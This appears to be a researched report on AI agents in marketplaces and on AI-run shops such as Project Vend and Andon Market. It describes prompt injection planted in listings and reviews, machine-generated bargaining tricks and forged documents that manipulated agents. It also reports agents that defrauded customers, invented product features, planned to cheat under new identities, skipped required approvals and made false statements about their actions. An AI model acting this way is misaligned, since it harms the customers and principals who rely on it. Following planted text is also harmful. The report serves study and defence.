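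The agents strongly favoured the first offer to arrive. Depending on the model and the market, they chose it 60–100% of the time, and they almost never chose the third. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, taking the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. The order of the search results, by contrast, hardly affected the leading models. They could compare businesses in a list but tended not to wait for offers that arrived one by one. A business therefore gains more by replying quickly than by making a better offer, which Bansal summed up as "speed beats quality" in a talk on *Magentic Marketplace*.

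Taking the first acceptable offer is harmless if the others are no better. It becomes expensive once sellers know that agents do this, because they can send a quick offer at a high price. A marketplace could remove the advantage of replying first by holding all the offers for a minute and delivering them together in random order.

Newer models do bargain, though this doesn't always get them a much better deal. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a buyer's agent bargains with a single seller, who opens above the buyer's reservation price. GPT-4.1 was careless in 95% of these negotiations. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash bargained diligently in about 90%, but still gave the seller nearly all of the surplus. Telling the agents to fight for the best outcome helped GPT-5.4 the most, but raised its share of the surplus by only 12 percentage points.

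### False awards, popularity and fear

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some claimed awards and certificates they did not have, some invented happy customers, and some warned that rival restaurants were unsafe. Others used prompt injection, adding text that posed as a system instruction to choose the business or avoid its competitors. The researchers counted how many payments each manipulative business received, out of a possible three.

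Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of these manipulations. In most cases, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash paid the manipulative business less than once on average, but the stronger prompt injection raised Gemini's average to 1.6 in the restaurant market. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B did much worse, and prompt injection often diverted all of their payments to the manipulative business. False claims about credentials and popularity also worked on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

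Counting choices can't distinguish between two claims that both win every time, even if one is much more powerful. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, instead measured the power of a claim in money. They showed a model two equivalent products, added one sentence to the first, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The table gives the price increase that each sentence offset for headphones.

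| Claim in the listing | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 10.4% | 1.8% | 9.8% | 13.4% |
| Top best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 14.0% | 8.0% | 8.7% | 15.1% |
| Recommended by experts | 19.8% | 8.4% | 1.6% | 4.0% | 14.0% |
| Only a few left | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model that responds to a claim can still have a low figure if it is very sensitive to price. All five models preferred the expert-recommended product when prices were equal, but Claude Sonnet chose a cheaper product even when the saving was small. The claim about low stock did little to make any of the models choose a product, and Claude Sonnet avoided the product that carried it. People are thought to be easily hurried by such claims, so agents may be better shoppers in this respect, but Buecheler and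 colleagues did not test people.

### Instructions hidden in reviews

Outsiders can also reach an agent through a real shop's reviews and pictures. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in the reviews and product details of a working copy of an online shop. They tested two browsing agents, each on GPT-5 and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacks succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the combination of agent and model.

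Attacks aimed at the shopper succeeded about half the time, but disrupted the shopper's task in fewer than a fifth of runs. Someone who asked for coffee would usually still get coffee, so they would have little reason to suspect anything. Attacks that promoted a product succeeded in 71–79% of runs if the product was in the same category as what the shopper wanted, and in about 30% if it was not.

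In a small test with packs of cola, Wang and colleagues added false promotional claims to the picture of the least popular pack and changed nothing else. The agents then chose that pack 77% of the time, up from 10%. Adding a low customer rating reduced this to 23%.

More capable agents will not necessarily be safer. Some attacks failed only because the agent got lost before it reached the planted text. In one set of tests, the attack worked in 71% of runs that started from the shop's home page and 97% of those that started at the planted text. An agent that navigates better will read more such text, so it must also resist that text better to stay as safe as before.

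### Absurd appeals

The manipulation tests used tricks that people had thought of. In a follow-up from Microsoft, *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate them. They gave it 2,500 Wikipedia articles on subjects from poker to ancient trade routes and asked it to draw bargaining strategies from each. This produced about 30,000 strategies, many of them absurd. In some, the buyer cited a non-existent treaty that capped the price, or said that its payment software was mathematically unable to offer more.

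They tested the strategies in a market with one buyer and one seller. The seller had ten coffee beans, which it valued at $4 each and the buyer valued at $8 each, so any price between $4 and $8 would benefit both. In 1,000 rounds of ordinary bargaining between two copies of GPT-5.1, neither side made a loss. When the buyer used the invented strategies, a GPT-5.1 seller sold at a loss in 0.5% of rounds, a Gemini 2.5 Flash seller in 0.2%, and a Qwen3-4B seller in 17.1%. The strategies were used against sellers' agents, but shoppers' agents run on the same models.

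Huang and colleagues suggest that training protects models mainly against tricks that work on people. Such tricks appear in training text, human raters recognise them as threats, and human testers try them. Hardly anyone would fall for a fictional coffee treaty, so models get little training in rejecting one. A model trained to be helpful then goes along with the story. The same agents resisted ordinary pressure, which fits this explanation.

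The experiment does not establish that the appeals work because they are absurd. An invented treaty is also a lie about the law, and an ordinary version of the same lie might have worked equally well. Testing an absurd and an ordinary version of each false claim would show whether the absurdity matters.

The low rates for the stronger models also understate the risk, because they are averages over thousands of strategies and a real buyer would reuse the few that worked. However, a minimum price of $4 in the seller's software would have prevented all of these losses.

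### Why sellers will keep trying

Much of what influences a shopping agent is ordinary marketing, which every seller has a reason to use. Prompt injection, by contrast, is usually treated as a security problem with an attacker and a victim. Suppose agents running on GPT-4o choose 100,000 times between two equivalent pairs of $130 headphones. If neither seller makes any claims, each gets about half the sales. If one adds the sentence about 10,000 customers, which may be true, it can charge about $17 more and still get half the sales, for roughly $840,000 in extra revenue.

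Sellers can also test which claims work. Buecheler and colleagues scored nine claims and picked the best, which offset 13 percentage points more of the price than the average claim did. Once one seller does this, its rivals have to follow or lose sales. Buecheler and colleagues cite earlier research in which sellers planted text to promote their own products and discredit others, which led to fewer recommendations for every product.

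Different people fall for different marketing, but *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) argues that AI agents' biases are far more uniform, which makes them worth exploiting at scale. More than 700 million people a week can use ChatGPT's shopping features, so a sentence that sways the underlying model can affect many shoppers at once. Exploitation doesn't require anyone to intend harm. If agents favour the first product in a list, sellers will find that the top position sells well and bid more for it, and the platform will earn more without knowing why.

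### Four kinds of defence

Developers have made real progress by training models to ignore instructions that come from a listing or a web page. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail less than 1% of the time on attacks that people wrote for a public contest. But these Google DeepMind researchers then used AI to write new attacks and revise them when they failed. Gemini 4 Argon resisted the attacks in 87% of test scenarios over 150 attempts, but in only 66% over 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted them in 10%, and the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 1% each.

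Kurakin and colleagues had switched off Google's other safeguards, and their attacks asked for harmless actions, which a model may have less reason to refuse. A complete product should therefore resist attacks better. But a seller can rewrite a listing as often as it likes, and if thousands of agents visit, it can make 320 attempts quickly.

A second approach is to separate instructions from data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that injection is hard to prevent because it arrives in content that neither the user nor the developer controls. In a design called CaMeL, one model plans the task from the user's request alone, while another reads the untrusted content and has no access to tools. Kurakin and colleagues mention CaMeL and a similar design, FIDES, but do not test either. Separation should keep instructions hidden in a review from triggering a payment. It offers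 less protection against a seller who falsely claims an award, because a shopping agent has to let sellers' descriptions influence its choice.

Payment systems can add their own checks. Google's AP2 protocol, developed with more than 60 organisations including Mastercard and PayPal, uses digitally signed "mandates" to authorise an agent's payments. But a signature alone is not enough. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) documents 33 structural weaknesses in three platforms already in use. In one attack, a service's description led the agent to send the user's money to the attacker's account. The signatures were valid and the records looked normal because the agent had approved the payment. To catch this, the software would have to check the recipient against a source that the seller cannot edit.

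The last option is to limit what an agent may do without asking. An instruction alone does not reliably enforce such a limit. In Liu's simulated negotiations, the models skipped a required approval in 2–23% of episodes, and obeyed an instruction planted in the other side's message in 5–57% of the episodes that contained one. Liu also tried extra prompting and a software guard on one model, but neither improved its overall record much, possibly because that record also counts leaks of private information, which a check on the final deal comes too late to prevent.

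Software could hold every payment until the user confirms it, which would stop purchases the user doesn't want. This would not help much when a planted review has steered the agent from one decent pair of headphones to another, because the user would find that as hard to notice as a badly negotiated price.

### How far a synthetic market resembles a real one

Small changes to a simulation can greatly change the results. GPT-4.1 captured almost none of the surplus as a buyer in *SocialReasoning-Bench*, but it captured 80% when Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) adapted the same marketplace task in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*. GPT-5.5 captured 98.5% in the adapted version, which may mean that the newest models have learned to bargain or that this seller was easier to beat. The researchers also trained a small 4-billion-parameter model on the task and raised its share from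 17% to 84%, so training can fix weak bargaining, at least when the test resembles the training.

Simulated markets are therefore more useful for finding weaknesses, and for comparing models under the same conditions, than for predicting how much money shoppers will lose. Comparisons can still mislead if a model is merely responding to the order of the options. *PriceBench* (2026), which studies how booking agents weigh price, quality and brand, checks for this first, because a model that always picks the first option has not revealed any preference.

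Sellers and customers in Bansal and colleagues' experiments also do not learn from past transactions. A restaurant that wins by answering first does not raise its prices the next day, and a customer who got a bad meal does not avoid the place or leave a review. Real sellers would learn to exploit the agents, making the results worse, but customers who can tell a bad purchase from a good one would improve the results by learning which sellers to avoid.

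## Repeated dealings when the buyer cannot judge quality

Customers can learn to avoid a bad restaurant more easily than a bad mechanic. If a garage replaces a gearbox and the car runs again, the owner still doesn't know whether a new cable would have been enough. Economists use the term "credence good" for a good or service whose quality or necessity the buyer cannot judge even after buying it. Car repairs, medical treatment and software projects are examples.

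*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) describes three ways a mechanic can cheat. The mechanic can overtreat, by replacing more parts than the car needs, or undertreat, by doing too little and billing for a car that still doesn't work. The mechanic can also do the right repair but overcharge, for example by billing for a new filter without changing the old one. The owner will notice undertreatment when the car breaks down, but may never discover the other two.

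### A market of AI mechanics

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had GPT-5.1 play both sides of such a market. Each market had four experts and four customers. A customer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem and did not know which. A full repair cost the expert $6 and fixed either problem, while a quick fix cost $2 and fixed only a small one. A customer gained $10 if the problem was solved and nothing if it wasn't, and paid the expert either way. A customer who stayed out of the market received $1.60.

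Experts posted a price for each repair before the customers chose. With no rules, a selfish expert earns the most by giving everyone the quick fix and charging for the full repair. The quick fix works half the time, so it is worth $5 to a customer on average. A customer who expects to get it should buy only if the full repair costs $3.40 or less.

Erlei and Meub compared this market with one where experts could charge only for the repair they had done, and another where experts were liable, meaning that they had to solve the customer's problem. Some experts were told to maximise their own earnings, some to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer, and some to maximise the two sides' total earnings. Others were given no objective.

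When the agents met only once and there were no rules, experts told to be selfish and those given no objective always planned to cheat. They asked $7 to $8 for a full repair and attracted no customers. Experts told to value fairness were mostly honest, but they also asked about $8 and attracted no customers. Only experts told to maximise total earnings attracted nearly every customer, and they charged about $6. Under a liability rule, every customer entered the market, whatever the experts' instructions.

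In the markets with itemised bills, customers seem to have chosen experts by price. Selfish experts charged about $5 for the quick fix and $9 for the full repair. They made $3 either way, so they had no financial reason to choose the wrong one, although they often planned to. Experts with no objective charged about $4 and $7. They made $2 on the quick fix and only $1 on the full repair, so they had a reason to undertreat. Every customer visited these cheaper experts instead of the selfish ones.

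### Sixteen rounds

In the longer markets, the same agents met for 16 rounds, and each had a record of its own past choices and earnings. In half of these markets, customers could also tell the experts apart. Prices fell over the first few rounds and most customers started to visit, but the fraud continued. The table shows the share of big problems that got only the quick fix, and the results for people who played almost the same game in Dulleck and colleagues' experiment.

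| Market | People | AI, no objective | AI, selfish | AI, fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules, anonymous experts | 73% | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| No rules, identifiable experts | 64% | 87% | 100% | 5% |
| Itemised bills, anonymous experts | 53% | 100% | 97% | 0% |
| Itemised bills, identifiable experts | 36% | 99% | 100% | 2% |

People cheated often too, but they cheated less when customers could recognise them or see what work they had done. Neither made much difference to most of the AI experts, whose honesty depended almost entirely on their instructions. AI customers also mostly chose the cheapest expert. An AI expert who had any customers usually had about three of the four, compared with one or two for a human expert. Without an instruction to care about others, AI experts sold repairs for an average of $2.70 to $4.70, while people charged more than $5.

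The low prices explain why customers came back, but they were not low enough to make a visit worthwhile. When customers could identify selfish experts and there were no rules, they paid $4.11 on average. A quick fix was worth $5 on average, so a visit left them $0.89 better off, compared with $1.60 for staying at home. The low prices should also have made customers suspicious, since an expert who charges $4.40 for a repair that costs $6 to perform probably doesn't plan to do it.

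Erlei and Meub also report that, without rules, making experts identifiable lowered total earnings if the experts were selfish and raised total earnings if they had no objective. With itemised bills, earnings rose in both cases. These differences are hard to interpret. If half the problems are small and every expert sells only the quick fix, a market can earn at most $12 a round on average. But the anonymous markets with selfish experts and no rules earned about $15, so their customers must have had mostly small problems. The fraud rates are more reliable because they are based only on customers with big problems.

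Telling experts to care about others nearly eliminated undertreatment, but those told to care about fairness gave 25–39% of customers with small problems an unnecessary full repair. Experts told to maximise total earnings lost about $1 a round when there were no rules, so a firm would be unlikely to use them. With itemised bills, however, fair experts earned $0.85 to $1.15 a round, more than selfish ones did under the same conditions. This suggests that honesty can be profitable, but all the experts in a market had the same instruction, and a selfish expert among fair ones might have earned even more.

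### Why repeat custom should keep sellers honest

The textbook reason to expect honesty is that a customer's future visits are worth more than one fraud. Suppose an honest mechanic charges $3 for the quick fix and $7 for the full repair, and so earns $1 per visit. Selling the quick fix for $7 earns $5, which is $4 more, but the customer may never return. If the customer would otherwise come back after each visit with probability *δ*, the expected number of future visits is *δ*/(1 − *δ*), and each is worth $1. Honesty pays if this is at least 4, which requires *δ* to be at least 0.8. (The same logic can discourage rival sellers from undercutting each other, which is bad for buyers.)

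For this to work, customers need to remember what happened, identify who did it and recognize that it was fraud. If they detect only half of all frauds, the expected penalty halves, and the mechanic needs to expect eight future visits rather than four.

Erlei and Meub's customers could remember past dealings, but in the anonymous markets they could not identify experts, so they could not punish one who had cheated them. In the other markets, they could identify experts but could detect only some of the fraud. They noticed a failed repair because it reduced their earnings, but they could not distinguish a successful quick fix at the full price from an honest full repair. They therefore had enough information to punish undertreatment, but mostly did not.

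Customers also had few good options. When all four experts cheat, changing experts achieves little, and the only effective punishment is to stop visiting any of them. The agents also knew that the game would end after round 16. An expert has no future business to protect in the last round, so customers should expect fraud then, whatever happens in round 15. Experts therefore have no reason to be honest in round 15 either, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Real customers rarely know which visit will be their last, so repeated dealings may discourage fraud more effectively outside the experiment. Still, people cheated less than the agents did, even though they faced the same deadline.

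Sellers' agents can recognise these gaps. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online market with public ratings in which GPT-4o played the buyers and sellers. When the researchers probed the sellers' intentions, all of the sellers planned to cheat near the end, and 63% planned to return under a new identity. The researchers also tested a deposit. Sellers could stake $8 on a claim of high quality, and a buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and win the deposit if the claim was false. Sales of falsely described goods fell from about 46 per simulation with ratings alone to 14 with the deposit. But buyers in this market learned the true quality after buying. For a credence good, someone else, such as a second mechanic, would have to judge the challenge.

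A seller's agent must also connect lost sales with its own behaviour. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI merchants write product listings. When the merchants were under pressure to compete, 63–80% of the features they added were false, even when they had been told to be honest. Lowering a merchant's rating after complaints reduced its sales but barely changed this share. The merchants became more honest only when the software also prompted them to reconsider what might have caused the fall in their rating. Without a lasting memory of that prompt, they started inventing features again once their ratings recovered.

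### Can agents learn whom to trust?

Customers might do better if they could compare several sources. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of this from August. A Claude model makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lies at a fixed rate. The model is not told that any scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlap, so a false one will eventually contradict an honest one.

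Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even as the liar lied more often, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell as low as 62%. Newer models generally came closer to a benchmark that ignored the liar as soon as the contradictions exposed it. The strongest agents can therefore learn whom to distrust without a warning, but a firm cannot yet assume this of every agent it might use. The test is also easier than choosing a mechanic, because a customer with only one diagnosis has nothing to compare it with.

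Weaker models may be able to identify reliable peers but not do so unless asked. When asked, most models in *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) could name the most reliable of four peers more than 90% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 25% by guessing. People start tracking how accurate their informants are in early childhood, according to research reviewed in *Under the Influence* (2026).

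GPT-5.1, the model in the repair markets, keeps track of its partners in some settings. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), agents played a series of games in which they could pay a coin to check a teammate's work, and relying on a wrong answer could eliminate them. With a consistently reliable teammate, GPT-5.1 made 0.4 checks per game, compared with 2.8 for a version with no memory of earlier games. If a teammate failed in the first game, GPT-5.1 made almost half of its later checks on that teammate. It may have been less careful in the repair markets because low prices distracted it, or because it had no honest expert to choose.

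Chen also found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the unreliable teammate more when failures came close together. After two failures in a row, it aimed 57% of its checks at that teammate, compared with 24% when the two failures were far apart, about the same as after a single failure. A dishonest seller could exploit this by spacing out its frauds.

Making agents more suspicious would create other problems. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios with exact odds and costs, so they could calculate the best choice at each of three steps. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at every step in 96.9% of scenarios, but Claude Sonnet 5 did so in only 62.3%. In 32 scenarios, checking a partner before a planned replacement was not worth the cost, but Claude Sonnet 5 checked anyway in 29 of them. Anthropic found a related problem in groups where each agent had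 different facts and one agent had a fact that should have changed the group's decision. With most models, the groups chose correctly only 17–36% of the time, often because they stuck with the early consensus. More suspicion might make agents even less willing to believe the one with the decisive fact.

### How high prices wear down a relationship

A principal can give its agent a rule to help it decide whom to trust. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a lasting relationship between two agents that follow such rules. The buyer's agent estimates an item's value and accepts only prices that leave its principal a set share of that value. The highest price it will accept is its reference price.

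Suppose the buyer wants to keep 20% of the item's value and the seller has promised to leave the buyer 20%. They agree on the share, but the seller's agent values the item at $100 and the buyer's agent values it at $90. So the seller asks for $80, but the buyer's reference price is $72, and there is no sale.

In Xie's model, the $80 offer also damages the relationship, even though the buyer rejects it, because it suggests that the seller is willing to take advantage. Xie measures the damage as a distance *r*, which starts at 1. The seller's expected profit is divided by *r*, which changes after each offer:

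new *r* = 1 + *ρ*(*r* − 1) + *γ* × (amount by which the offer exceeds the reference price).

Here *ρ* is the share of past damage that remains and *γ* is the harm done by each extra dollar. If *ρ* is 0.78 and *γ* is 0.05, the $8 excess raises *r* from 1 to 1.4, which cuts the next period's expected profit by 29%. If the seller then stays within the reference price, the loss shrinks to 24% and then 20%. The seller's agent should therefore forgo the higher price if these future losses, discounted for delay, are at least as large as the immediate gain from it.

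This is the textbook argument for honesty applied to prices, and it has the same weaknesses. A seller who expects the relationship to end soon has little to lose. The penalty also depends on the buyer being able to attribute the offer to the seller. A seller can avoid that by switching identities, so the penalty can never exceed the cost of getting a new one.

Xie does not test the model on AI agents, but cites evidence that people react to prices in this way. In one field experiment, customers who had recently paid more for an item and then saw it at a deep discount ordered 14.8% less over the next 28 months. A firm could program its buying agent to remember high offers too. But a rule based only on price would not protect the firm from a bad mechanic, because in the model a useless repair priced below the reference price does not damage the relationship.

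Verification can help only if it covers the fact in dispute. In the $80 example, evidence behind the seller's estimate might settle whether the item is worth $90 or $100, but proof that the seller kept its promise to leave 20% would not. If the buyer instead suspects that the seller broke that promise, evidence about the item's value would not help. Sellers may also provide too little verification, because they pay for it while buyers get some of the benefit.

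Itemised bills prevent overcharging by proving which repair the mechanic did, but they too cannot prove which repair the car needed. When a mechanic does too little, the customer can hold him liable without proving the diagnosis, just by showing that the car still doesn't work. But liability does not stop a mechanic from replacing a gearbox when a new cable would have been enough.

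## Project Vend and other shops run by AI

In 2025, Anthropic had an AI agent run a small shop in its San Francisco office. It set up the experiment, called Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents run businesses. The AI customers in the repair markets could only pay a posted price or stay away, but Anthropic's employees could also argue with the agent, come back the next day and tell their colleagues what had worked, as customers of any real shop can.

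### A fridge, some baskets and an iPad

The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. An agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. Its system prompt, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, told Claudius to "generate profits" by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

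Claudius could search the web, change prices at the checkout and email wholesalers. Its emails went to Andon Labs, which posed as the wholesalers without telling Claudius and sent people to restock the fridge. Anthropic gave Claudius tools for keeping notes because the shop's full history would not fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Once a message no longer fitted, Claudius could use it in a decision only if it had made a note of it and looked up that note.

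Claudius quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products when someone asked for a brand of chocolate milk, and it refused requests for dangerous items. But the shop lost money over the first phase. Its value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes and priced them below cost.

### Why the shop lost money

An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted their own, and Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes would cost. Its instructions and tools did not require it to check first. Claudius also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind.

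Customers also talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, which other people then used to lower prices it had already quoted them. It gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and said it would eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The staff discount effectively lowered prices for nearly every customer. If an item costs $8 and sells for $10, taking 25% off turns a $2 profit into a 50-cent loss.

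Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant such requests. In an ordinary chat, the model should usually help the person asking, but a customer who asks for a discount is the counterparty, and agreeing costs the principal money. Weak memory probably explains part of the relapse, because the model had decided to stop giving discounts days earlier, while each new request was in its immediate context.

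For a time, Claudius also told customers to pay into a Venmo account that did not exist, much as Cursor's support bot invented a login policy. Anthropic later gave Claudius a tool that creates payment links, which should prevent this error because the software, not the model, supplies the account details.

### The blue blazer

On 31 March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, where nobody by that name worked. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight, it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional address of the Simpsons. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's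 security team.

Claudius stopped after working out that the date was April Fool's Day. It then wrote in its notes about a meeting, also invented, at which security staff explained that someone had modified it as a joke to believe it was a person. It went back to selling snacks, but the false explanation was now in the notes it relied on for its accounts.

Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode. The setup misled the agent in small ways, for example by telling it that it was using email when it was using Slack. Anthropic also points to how unpredictable models can be when they work through very long histories. One episode is not enough to show whether either of these caused it, and Anthropic does not claim that other agents will do the same.

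### A checklist and a chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic had not trained a model for shopkeeping or added any new defences against manipulation.

Compulsory procedures were among the most useful changes. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to research the price and delivery time before answering. It quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. Its inventory system also always displayed what it had paid for each item. With both changes, Claudius saw the relevant cost when it set a price, so the shop no longer depended on it remembering to look. Customer-management software likewise showed it past orders. A second agent, Clothius, took over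 T-shirts and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit.

Anthropic also appointed a chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, to set targets and approve financial decisions. Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A full refund costs the shop as much revenue as four 25% discounts on the same item, so the shop had not become as strict as the fall in discounts suggests. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite Cash.

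Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and tended to miss the same problems. The two sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". In one business update, Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a $15,000 target and said $12,287.25 remained, which was about $64 too low. It also approved a contract to fix the price of 400 pounds of onions until January. A staff member then told the agents that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

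It is hard to tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic kept adjusting the setup. Its employees were also getting bored of asking for discounts, which would have helped the shop's finances even if Claudius had not improved.

### Seventy journalists

Anthropic found new customers for Claudius at The Wall Street Journal, where the agent ran a vending machine for three weeks from mid-November 2025. The newsroom tried the setups from both phases in turn, according to Joanna Stern's account, republished by To Vima.

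The first version was strict while only a handful of people could message it. Then Stern opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists. Over more than 140 messages, Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, persuaded Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it eventually declared a free-for-all meant to last a day. Her colleague Rob Barry then accused it of breaking a company rule he had made up, about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. It was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

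After a week, Anthropic introduced the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. For a while it rejected requests for lower prices. Long then returned with a PDF stating that the business was a public-benefit corporation devoted to "fun, joy and excitement", and forged board minutes suspending Cash's powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed these on to Cash. After some discussion, Cash accepted the board's decision, and everything was free again.

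Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals because its context window had filled up. That would explain the 140-message conversation better than the forged minutes. A fresh agent might have believed the minutes too, since it would have had no list of the real board members to check them against. Showing the same PDF to a new copy of the agent would have helped settle this. Cash was not an independent check, because it got its information from Claudius and had no better way of verifying it.

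The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1313* records the losses as unintentional harm caused by a "lack of capability or robustness". This automatic classification leaves out the people who deceived the agent, so a firm searching such records for fraud against its own agents could easily miss this case.

### What customers learn by coming back

Claudius's customers worked together and often shared a channel with it, unlike the simulated customers in Tau-bench, who are strangers to the agent and to each other. If one person won a concession from Claudius, the others could learn of it and get the same. A human shopkeeper can give a friend a quiet discount and refuse the next customer, but Claudius gave discounts as codes that anyone could quote back to it, and it had trouble explaining why one customer should pay more than another. The cost of each concession therefore depended on how many people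 heard about it.

Customers also changed their methods when the agent changed. Long told a story to the first version and forged documents for the second. At Anthropic, employees who got tired of asking for discounts tried to buy gold bars below the market price. During a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee claimed without evidence that his whole part of the company backed the name "Big Dawg", which was later changed to "Big Mihir". Claudius believed him and announced that an employee called Mihir was now the chief executive, and Anthropic had to step in. It is worth making agents resist known tricks, but the same customers may well find new ones.

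Claudius did not learn reliably from these encounters. A human cashier who had fallen for one fake rule would probably be suspicious of the next official-looking document, especially one from the same newsroom. Claudius could have become more careful only if it had recorded who deceived it and consulted that record, or if Anthropic had changed its instructions.

### A store open to the public

Andon Labs later opened a shop to the public, Andon Market, in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. According to a New York Times report, republished by The Star as *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), an agent called Luna had $100,000, a debit card, premises that cost $7,500 a month and instructions to make a profit. Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock and hired the staff, whom Andon Labs formally employs.

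Luna has had trouble with memory and routine management. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale. Its mistakes with the work schedule closed the shop for three days. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, adds that Luna made false statements about its actions and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

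In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but took no contractual action until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. It then recommended the dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Luna's leniency resembles Claudius's with discounts, in that it kept giving way to someone it dealt with every week and did not apply its own written rule until it was reminded.

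The store has not made a profit. Luna had predicted one within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By September, the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 and sales were far below the cost of running the model, SFGATE reported in an article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). If Luna's account pays the rent, five months' rent of $37,500 explains most of the fall. A human manager with the same lease might also have struggled, but nobody ran a similar shop with one for comparison.

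A photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026), from 2 December, shows that Luna now runs on Claude Fable 5.2, a much stronger model. The shop's iPad also displays $26,247.21 with no explanation. This could be the remaining balance, which would mean the shop has used up about three quarters of its money, or something else, such as total sales.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has had similar problems with a different developer's model, Google's Gemini. The café's agent, Mona, started in April with about $21,000. Within a month it had spent more than $16,000 and taken $5,700 in sales, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs explained that Mona loses track of old orders once they drop out of its context window. Other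 mistakes have less to do with memory. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where the staff said they would probably explode, according to Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. In November, the café still made fewer than ten sales on most days, and running the model often cost at least as much as the day's takings, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

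### How much to make of invited stunts

Some observers don't take these shops very seriously. FlowingData (2025) assumed that Anthropic knew in advance how the newsroom test would go. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose for Andon Market except to advertise the start-up behind it.

The criticism is partly right, especially about the newsroom. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the experiment, said that the model had fewer guardrails than the public version of Claude. The journalists were invited to find faults, and Graham praised them as testers. They risked nothing by lying, whereas a customer who forged board minutes to get a free PlayStation from a real shop would be committing fraud. The $1,000 loss is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary shop would lose.

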